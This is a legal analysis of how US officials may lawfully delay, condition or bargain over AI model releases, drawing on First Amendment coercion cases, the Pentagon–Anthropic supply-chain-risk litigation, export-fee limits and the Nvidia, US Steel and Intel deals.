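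In May 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Axios' *Supreme Court sides with NRA over First Amendment lawsuit* (2024) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor as writing that officials may not coerce private parties to "punish or suppress views that the government disfavors". LexPlug's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* notes that although some of the policies were illegal, this did not protect Vullo, because she allegedly aimed to suppress the group's wider advocacy. A regulator can therefore break the law by offering to overlook a real violation if the aim is to suppress advocacy.

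Despite the NRA's Supreme Court victory, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, dismissed the suit in 2025, seven years after the NRA filed it, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The judges found that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. An official who did the same today would find immunity harder to claim, because the Supreme Court has now ruled on these facts. Immunity also does not block an injunction, the remedy a developer with a delayed model would want.

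Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*. Biden administration officials had repeatedly urged social media companies, sometimes angrily, to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Two states and five users sued. The Court held by six votes to three that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials. A similar problem of proof would arise over GPT-5.6, because OpenAI might have wanted two more weeks of testing anyway.

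### Four factors, applied to a delayed launch

The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce". Lower courts consider how the official worded the request, whether the official had regulatory authority, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Sotomayor treated these factors as useful guides and did not require all of them. The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* explains that the Second Circuit was wrong to consider the NRA's allegations one at a time instead of together.

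A request for a short delay, with reasons and an invitation to discuss them, looks like persuasion. Officials asked OpenAI to start GPT-5.6 with a limited preview, but nobody has published their exact words. The 90-minute deadline that Anthropic says it received in June was close to a command. A courteous request can still be coercive, as the Rhode Island commission's requests were.

The two White House offices that approached OpenAI have no licensing authority, but the Commerce Department had just used an export order against Anthropic. The legality of that order is doubtful, but this might not matter much, because the Court in *Bantam Books* did not require the commission to have its own power to punish.

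The recipient's reaction is evidence of how it understood the request. Lloyd's allegedly agreed to drop gun groups after one meeting. OpenAI complained publicly about the request but also defended the limited preview, so its reaction could support either side. Internal messages showing that executives feared an order like the one against Anthropic would be much better evidence, but a company with another model due in a few months may not want to produce them.

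No public account describes an explicit threat to OpenAI, but the White House has said it threatened Anthropic with export controls before imposing them. Kessler's remark to Congress about his bureau's "tools" came in July, too late to affect the request over GPT-5.6, but a developer that received a later request could quote it.

The demand that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 therefore looks coercive, while the request to OpenAI is a closer case. But coercion does not always violate the First Amendment. A health inspector, for example, can threaten to close a dirty restaurant. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in her separate opinion in *Vullo* that a court must also ask how the coercion burdened speech. In *Bantam Books*, the coercion kept books off the shelves, so the burden was obvious. A developer would have to convince a judge that holding back a model burdens speech in a similar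 way.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

Developers would probably begin with two cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to explain their ideas to one another. The panel struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion and did not ensure prompt review by a judge. The court later withdrew the opinion so more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did.

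Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the restrictions were lawful. By the time of these rulings, encryption came under the Export Administration Regulations, the same rules that Lutnick used against Fable 5. A national security purpose therefore does not automatically exempt an export rule from First Amendment review.

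The comparison to source code works best for published weights, which researchers can study and modify. It is imperfect even there, because people write and read source code, while training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. Code also performs tasks in addition to expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. Officials worried about a model's hacking ability would make the same argument.

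A developer that launches a hosted model publishes no code or weights, so it would have to claim First Amendment protection for the model's answers or for its own choices about how the model should answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expressive, but Justice Barrett, concurring, questioned whether this would hold if an AI tool made the choices. A developer could reply that its staff spend months deciding what values and manner a model should have. But it usually cannot predict a particular answer, and it often tells customers not to treat the answers as its own views.

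The best-known ruling on AI output only partly supports developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let product-defect claims over the app proceed. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. That right may be the best argument for a hosted model, since an adult who asks about history or medicine wants information regardless of who, if anyone, is speaking. The June order formally excluded only foreigners, and foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own, so Anthropic would have had to rely on its own rights and those of users in the United States.

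Even if a court accepted that a release is speech, officials might still win. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or shut it down in the United States. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech but upheld it because the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data was unrelated to what people said on the app. A judge would probably apply a similar test to a hold on a model's release based on its hacking ability, asking whether the hold restricted much more speech than the danger required. An order covering every prompt from every foreign user might fail that test, while a two-week staged release would be more likely to pass. A developer would have a stronger argument against the 2026 review's lack of published criteria or a final deadline, because it resembles the discretion that troubled the judges in Bernstein's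 case.

### What protects a developer if a release is not speech

The Fifth Amendment would still require fair procedure. Before the government brands a company a security risk and takes away a legal right, it must usually explain why and let the company answer, unless the matter is urgent. A developer could also argue that the statute the government relied on did not authorise the order. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action. To challenge the June order, Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the order was unreasonable.

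These protections work better against an order than against a request. An official who calls a developer and asks it to delay a release has not formally taken anything away. If the developer agrees, it may have no government decision to challenge.

A company can claim retaliation without proving that its model is speech. Retaliation is government action taken to punish lawful speech, a lawsuit or another protected act. The company must show that it did something protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from doing it again, and that the protected act was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the protected act. Officials may therefore refuse an export licence because a model is dangerous, but not to punish its developer for criticising the President.

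### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without human control. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work while these limits were in force, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These largely undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the two lawsuits that followed.

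In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

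Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that treating the company as a threat to national security contradicts treating it as essential.

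Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". As written, the ban covered even work unrelated to the military.

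On March 3, Hegseth formally invoked 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the four-page risk assessment, although the department's rules assigned that job to its intelligence chief. He wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

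Hegseth also used a second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. The company filed both cases on March 9.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
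| Early ruling | March 26: judge blocks the designation | April 8: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Status | Ruling still in effect in late September | Request for rehearing filed October 13, undecided on November 20 |

### Two courts, two explanations

Lin's preliminary injunction of March 26 covered the section 3252 designation, Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as saying that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". She thought the stated reasons were probably a pretext for unlawful retaliation. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban was still in force, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants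 Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation.

In August Lin made her ruling final on most of Anthropic's claims, including retaliation and lack of due process. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. At a July hearing they described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin answered that the same is true of other companies' models, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason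 for singling it out. She traced that distrust mainly to the company's public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit saw the dispute differently. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that the judges also found Anthropic had not shown that its speech was chilled while the case was pending.

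In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the Pentagon's section 4713 designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). They rejected the speech and due process claims. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

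Both courts could accept that refusing a contract term is not itself speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) takes that view of Anthropic's refusal, but adds that the company's retaliation claim could still succeed if officials had a retaliatory motive. The courts disagree mainly about why Hegseth acted. His ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit, because it came two days before Amodei's public refusal and made the designation depend on the contract terms. Hegseth had also ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the same "any lawful use" provision.

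Michael expressly counted statements to the press as part of the risk in his assessment, which supports Lin. The breadth of the punishment also supports her, because a ban on unrelated business does not protect a military computer from sabotage. Her inference from a government brief is weaker. She read the brief as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms, but Hegseth's ultimatum had offered Anthropic that option.

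The two rulings can be partly reconciled, because Lin was judging a presidential directive and a ban on private commerce, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion under another statute. But Hegseth signed both designations at the same time in the same dispute, so it would be odd if he had acted out of spite in one and honest concern in the other.

Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

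### How far a buyer's freedom goes

The Pentagon's basic argument is that a customer may choose its terms. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reported that the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in an emergency. This is reasonable up to a point. Anthropic has no right to a military contract, and a commander might sensibly prefer a supplier with fewer restrictions. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and her injunction did not require it to use Claude.

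A customer cannot ordinarily tell other people what to buy. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic would have made contractors choose between the company and the Pentagon, even for civilian work. Government lawyers conceded that he had no statutory authority for it. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the value of its Pentagon agreement. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also went beyond an ordinary customer's powers, because a customer cannot normally force a seller to supply a product on the customer's terms.

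Even a government purchasing decision can be unlawful if the motive is to punish speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of their speech on public matters. Courts balance that protection against the government's interests as a customer. At the July hearing, Lin asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

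The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives a government buyer more freedom than Lin did. If it stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from covered military work, including subcontracts, in response to restrictions the supplier states openly. The industry group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Kevin Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The government answers, in remarks quoted by Law&Crime, that judicial deference is "at its apex" when the Secretary predicts a security risk.

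Being a buyer does not give the government a right to delay a public launch. When officials ask OpenAI to keep a model from its customers, or forbid Anthropic to serve foreigners, they are controlling sales to other people. They need legal power to regulate those sales, and the Pentagon's freedom to reject Claude does not provide it. Officials might still try to combine the roles of buyer and regulator by approving a model's release only if its developer accepts the military's terms. That would raise a separate question about which conditions they may attach to a permission.

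Retaliation would also be harder to prove over a release date than it was over the Pentagon's ban. Anthropic could point out that it was already suing the government when Lutnick issued the June order, and that Hegseth celebrated the result. But officials had a reported jailbreak to cite, they lifted the order in less than three weeks, and they soon asked OpenAI to limit a model as well. A judge could easily conclude that they would have issued the order even without a grudge. In the Pentagon case, Lin had public insults from the President and a written assessment that listed criticism in the press among the dangers. A private phone call about a launch date would leave much less evidence of motive.

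## What officials may lawfully ask for in return

US law has no general rule against officials asking a company for something unrelated in return for a permission. Narrower rules bar them from making a company give up a constitutional right, charging it a fee for an export licence, or taking a bribe. Officials also need some legal power over the release, which is often doubtful for a hosted model.

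A condition is related if it addresses the risk that officials give as their reason for the delay, as a better hacking filter would and a discount for the Pentagon would not. The more broadly officials describe that risk, the more demands count as related. Few demands are related to the danger that foreign spies will use one particular model to find flaws in software, but if officials cite only "national security", almost any demand might qualify, including a military contract.

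A demand unrelated to the release is more likely to break one of the narrower rules, and it gives a judge more reason to doubt the official's motive. It may still be lawful, because Congress sometimes lets officials bargain over a wide range of subjects. A related demand can also be unlawful, since an official with no power over a release cannot require even a sensible repair.

### Giving up a right to get a benefit

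Robert Sindermann taught at a Texas junior college on one-year contracts. He also led a teachers' association, testified before the state legislature and publicly disagreed with the college's regents. In 1969 the regents declined to renew his contract and gave him no hearing. Because he had no tenure, they could have let him go for many reasons, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) that they could not do so to punish his criticism. The Court reasoned that a government could otherwise deny benefits to "produce a result which [it] could not command directly". Sindermann still had to prove that the regents had acted because of his criticism.

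The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits what officials may demand in exchange for allowing a release. A company that relies on it must first show that the Constitution would forbid the government from ordering the same thing directly. Officials cannot order a developer to praise the President, so they cannot require praise as a condition of allowing a release. But the Constitution lets governments require companies to repair dangerous products, so the doctrine gives a developer little help against a demand for a better filter.

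The U.S. Supreme Court has found the doctrine harder to apply when the benefit is money. In 2003 Congress offered billions of dollars to private groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but only to those with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected that declaring this would make it harder to work with the prostitutes they were trying to protect from infection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a group that dislikes a funding condition should ordinarily decline the money. But while Congress may decide which activities it pays for, it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. The required declaration did that, because a group cannot profess a belief in its federally funded work and deny it elsewhere.

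Roberts admitted that this line is "hardly clear", since the government can always define its programme to include the disputed condition. Officials reviewing AI models could try this by defining the review as a partnership with companies that share the government's aims.

The argument that a recipient can decline the offer is much weaker for a hold on a release than for a grant, which favours the developer. A charity that turns down federal money can carry on with private donations, whereas a developer that refuses a condition on an export licence has no other lawful way to serve the customers the licence covers. However, the doctrine protects only constitutional rights, and much of what a developer could give, such as computing time or a lower price, involves no speech.

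### The land-permit cases

The Supreme Court's strictest limits on bargaining over permissions come from disputes about building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission worried that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and asked the couple to let the public walk along their beach in return for a permit. The Court found no connection, or "nexus", between this concern and the request, because a path along the beach would not improve the view from the road.

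*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a requirement of "rough proportionality" between what officials demand and the harm a project would cause. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her hardware store, and the city asked her for land for flood drainage and a bicycle path. Both demands had some connection with the project, which would increase water run-off and traffic. But the city had said only that the path *could* reduce traffic, without estimating by how much.

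Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his Florida land, much of it classified as wetland, and offered to give up the right to develop about 11 more. The local water district told him to shrink the project to one acre or pay for improvements to public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that both tests applied, although the district had taken nothing from him and one of its proposals involved only money. Justice Samuel Alito saw no difference between a permit "approved if" the owner complies and one "denied until" he does. He also rejected the argument that officials who may refuse a permit outright may therefore attach any condition to it.

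Alito gave two reasons for the tests. A permit is often worth far more than the property officials want, so the owner will give in to an unreasonable demand. But building also burdens other people, and officials may fairly ask the owner to offset that burden. Both reasons apply well to a frontier model, because clearance may be worth billions of dollars to the developer and the launch may leave hospitals and banks with more cyberattacks to repel.

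If the tests applied to model releases, a demand for a better hacking filter would pass. A demand that the developer help hospitals repair their software would have the required connection, but officials would need to show that its size roughly matched the extra danger from the model. A demand for shares in the company would fail because it has no such connection.

**The land-permit tests probably do not currently apply to a model release.** No court is known to have applied them to one. Alito's majority opinion stressed that the demand on Koontz burdened "a specific parcel of real property". A model is not land, and many demands officials might make would not take property of any kind. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the majority had already gone too far by extending the tests to demands for money, which could involve judges in disputes over ordinary local fees.

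Two other rulings keep the question open. One is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court held that the Constitution protects personal property as well as land, and that selling raisins across state lines is not a special benefit for which the government can demand something in return. A developer could make the same argument about selling access to a model.

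The government would cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker had to submit secret test data to get permission to sell its products. The Court accepted that the data were property, but held that a company that knew the terms and submitted data anyway generally had no claim, provided that the terms were rationally related to a legitimate public purpose. The justices in *Horne* distinguished *Monsanto* partly because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A model that can break into computers looks more like a pesticide, which strengthens officials' case for requiring safety data but not obviously their case for demanding shares in the developer.

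Even if the strict tests applied, officials could avoid them under *Koontz* by offering the owner a single lawful alternative. Suppose they tell a developer that it can either fix the filter before launching, or launch today and give the government shares. If the first option were genuine, the developer would have a weak claim. But officials who wanted the shares could make the repair slow and its standard vague.

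### Limits on payment

Section 4815(c) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code bans one kind of payment outright, providing that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. The ban is part of the 2018 law behind the June order, so Commerce could not lawfully have sold Anthropic a licence for cash. It gives much less protection when officials ask a company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, because the company has not applied for a licence.

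Section 4815 also requires Commerce to decide applications quickly and explain any refusal to the applicant, and Congress added that a decision should generally take no more than 30 days. A developer subject to a formal licence requirement therefore has some procedural protections that the voluntary review does not offer. The meaning of "fee" is less clear. Cash and a share of revenue are the clearest examples. Free computing time or company shares could be worth as much, but a government lawyer would argue that Congress meant charges for paperwork.

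The Constitution separately forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing* describes a 1998 Supreme Court case about a harbour charge of 0.125 per cent of a cargo's value. The government called it a user fee, but an exporter argued that it was a tax on exports and won. A charge for serving foreign users of a hosted model might escape the clause if a court decided that a model's answers are not "articles". But it would be awkward for Commerce to argue this after justifying its control over those users by treating their access as an export.

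A payment can also be unlawful because an official imposed it without Congress's authority. Only Congress can levy taxes, although it can let agencies charge for the cost of a particular service, such as processing a form. An official who asked a developer for 10 per cent of a model's revenue would be raising general income for the government, well beyond the cost of testing the model.

An agency also generally cannot keep the money it collects. Under 31 U.S.C. 3302(b), an official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury, and Congress then decides how to spend it. Commerce could not take $50 million from a developer and use it to expand its testing unit unless a statute allowed it. The rule removes one temptation to demand payment, but it does little to stop officials from asking a company to pay somebody else, such as a university or a fund the President likes.

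### Why criminal law covers so little of this

Many people would call it extortion or bribery to hold a product back until its maker pays. Both crimes are narrower than that.

The federal bribery statute forbids officials to corruptly seek anything of value, for themselves or for another person or entity, in return for being influenced in an official act. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), a former governor of Virginia and his wife had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his food supplement. The Supreme Court threw out the governor's convictions because the jury might have thought that arranging a meeting counted as an official act. Clearing or blocking a model is a much more definite use of power, so an official who sold a clearance probably could not rely on *McDonnell*. Prosecutors would have more difficulty with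 the benefit, because an official who asks for a cheaper model for the army, or shares for the Treasury, is not seeking anything for himself or for a private recipient of his choice.

Extortion law has a similar gap. The main federal statute, the Hobbs Act, covers robbery and extortion that obstruct commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Robbery, Extortion, and Bribery in One Place*. Extortion under the Act includes cases in which an official obtains property "under color of official right", meaning by misusing a public office.

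Frank Robbins tried to use that provision after he bought a guest ranch in Wyoming. The previous owner had allowed the federal government to use a road across the ranch, but the Bureau of Land Management had failed to record the agreement, so Robbins owned the land free of it. A bureau official demanded that he grant the same access. Robbins refused, and says officials then harassed him to change his mind. They cancelled his right to cross federal land, reduced his recreation permit from five years to one and filmed his guests on a cattle drive. They also brought criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him after 30 minutes.

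In *Wilkie v. Robbins* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the officials had not committed extortion under the Hobbs Act, because they sought the property only for the government. Historically, the crime meant selling public favours for private gain. It did not cover officials who were overzealous on the public's behalf, and Robbins could not cite any decision in the Act's 60 years that had applied the Act to such officials.

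Robbins also lost his claim for damages under the Constitution, with two justices dissenting. In a retaliation case, a judge asks why officials acted. The majority said Robbins was instead complaining that they had pushed too hard, and it saw no workable way to measure that. As long as the officials had the authority to withdraw his permits, they could let him know that his cooperation would affect how strictly they enforced the rules.

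That reasoning only partly helps officials who bargain over model releases. The Bureau of Land Management clearly controlled access to federal land, but Commerce's power over remote use of a hosted model is doubtful. In addition, Robbins sought damages from individual officials, which courts grant less readily than an injunction.

Some demands fall outside the Hobbs Act even if the official benefits personally. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Sekhar v. United States* that extortion requires property that one person can transfer to another. Forcing someone to do something is coercion, a separate offence that Congress did not include in the Act. An official who threatened to hold up a model's release to make a company change its chatbot policy would therefore be hard to prosecute for extortion.

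Campaign donations are transferable, but a separate rule applies to them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCormick v. United States* (1991) concerned a West Virginia legislator who had received money from doctors interested in a bill. The Court required proof that he took the money in return for an explicit promise, because politicians regularly accept donations from people whom their decisions affect. A donation made a week before a favourable decision may look bad but still not meet that standard.

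### Nvidia's payments for chip licences

Three recent deals outside AI models show how these limits work in practice. The deal most like a sale of clearance began in April 2025, when Commerce required a licence for Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. In August, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China to secure licences. Trump said openly that he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something".

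In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), several former officials said the arrangement appeared to break the ban on licence fees. A BIS official offered the possible defence that the licences themselves did not mention the payment. This defence is weak if the companies would not have got the licences without agreeing to pay. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected that if the chips threaten national security, taking 15 per cent of the revenue does not make them safer, and if they do not, the restriction is hard to justify.

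When the administration extended the idea to a more powerful chip, the H200, it raised the share to 25 per cent and changed the method. Dong (2026) explains the new method in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*. The chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing to qualify for a licence for export to China. The government charges a 25 per cent import duty when they arrive. Virtually all chips that stay in the country are exempt, so the duty falls almost entirely on those bound for China.

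ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that an import duty may let the government collect its cut without breaching the fee ban. The government can say it is charging for the import, under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which covers imports that threaten national security, and not for the licence. Dong replies that the duty is the price of using the licensing route, wherever officials collect it. She also argues that section 232 is meant to limit imports, while this import happens only because the government insists on it.

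The new method also strengthens the objection that the charge is an unconstitutional export tax. The government could argue that H20 chips shipped directly from Taiwan were not exports from any American state, so the ban did not apply, but the H200s do leave from American soil. Dong makes a strong case on both grounds, although a judge might hesitate to question the real purpose of a tariff that the President has justified by national security.

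According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the duty and the new licensing rule took effect on January 15, 2026. Nvidia had little reason to sue, because keeping 75 per cent of its Chinese revenue was better than losing all of it. Dong thinks rival chipmakers, cloud companies, American customers and some states could sue instead. Kamlager-Dove's bill, the *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (October 2025), would ban such payments and require refunds within 30 days of becoming law.

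### The golden share in US Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel needed approval under a law on foreign acquisitions to buy US Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. Trump reopened the review and allowed the deal in June, on conditions. Nippon promised to invest $11 billion and keep US Steel's headquarters and production in the country. The government also received a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets it appoint a director and veto certain decisions, such as closing a plant or moving jobs abroad. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the prospect of a permanent block had forced Nippon to improve its offer.

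Critics called this an alarming extension of government power over a private company. According to Butler Eagle's *Trump gets 'golden share' power in U.S. Steel buyout*, Trump himself controls the golden share while he is in office, and federal agencies take over under later presidents.

The government's golden share in U.S. Steel has a strong legal defence because Congress expressly authorised this kind of bargaining. *Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* explains that officials reviewing a foreign purchase may "negotiate, enter into or impose" conditions to resolve a security concern. Courts cannot review the President's finding that such a concern exists. A company can still bring some constitutional claims, and an earlier case entitles it to see and answer the unclassified evidence. But the article identifies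 no constitutional right that the golden share appears to violate.

The condition also relates to the stated risk, at least by the government's account. Officials said they feared losing domestic steel production, and the veto protects domestic steel plants. When US Steel announced in September 2025 that it would close its works in Granite City, Illinois, which had about 800 jobs, the administration used the veto to stop the closure. The company was still complying when the analysis appeared in 2026. No comparable statute lets officials negotiate conditions for the release of an American AI model.

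### The Intel stake

On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past business links with China. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9 per cent of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, by converting grants Intel was due to receive for making chips in the United States, according to The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*. By spring 2026 the stake was worth about four times what the government had paid. The government has to vote its shares as the board directs, so it has much less control over Intel than over US Steel.

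Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued on the company's behalf on March 5, 2026. Tan and Lutnick are among the defendants, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). Paisner argues that no law lets the government acquire Intel shares and that Intel got nothing meaningful for them, because it had already earned the money. A former assistant defence secretary welcomed the challenge in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*.

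The government's best argument for the deal is that Intel agreed to it. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts the deal with President Truman's 1952 seizure of steel mills, which the owners opposed and the Supreme Court struck down. Trump also used money that Congress had appropriated to support chip-making. But Lawfare acknowledges that some companies may be consenting under duress, and consent cannot give an agency a power that Congress withheld. In the latest reported step, the Commerce Department moved the case challenging the deal from Delaware state court to federal court on April 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

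Neither Intel nor Nvidia sued. A company that has just made concessions to end a dispute with the government has strong reason to leave any legal challenge to others.

### A ladder of demands

Suppose Commerce requires an export licence for a hosted model because of the model's hacking ability, as it did in June 2026, and then offers to lift the requirement if the developer does one of seven things.

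| Demand | Main legal rule | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the stated flaw | Commerce's power over the release | Weak |
| Share test results | Protection of trade secrets | Weak if officials keep them confidential |
| Give early access to the next model | Limits of export law and the June order on voluntary review | Moderate |
| Serve the military without usage limits | Purposes of the export-control statute | Strong under the statute, uncertain under the Constitution |
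| Drop a lawsuit | First Amendment right to go to court | Strong, unless the suit is about the hold |
| Transfer equity | Fee ban and protection of property | Strong |
| Support the president's party | First Amendment and bribery law | Very strong |

**Asking the developer to fix the stated flaw** would meet even the land-permit tests, and BIS routinely attaches conditions to its licences. The developer could still argue that Commerce has no power over remote use. It would have a stronger case if officials asked for a filter that nobody could ever bypass, because a condition that no company can meet is effectively a ban.

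Officials may ask a developer to **share test results**. They need evidence about a model's dangers, and *Monsanto* supports a demand for it. Under the same ruling, though, Monsanto had a valid claim for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, if the government later disclosed or used the data in breach of that promise. A developer should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality before it hands anything over. Its objection would be much stronger if officials passed the results to a competitor.

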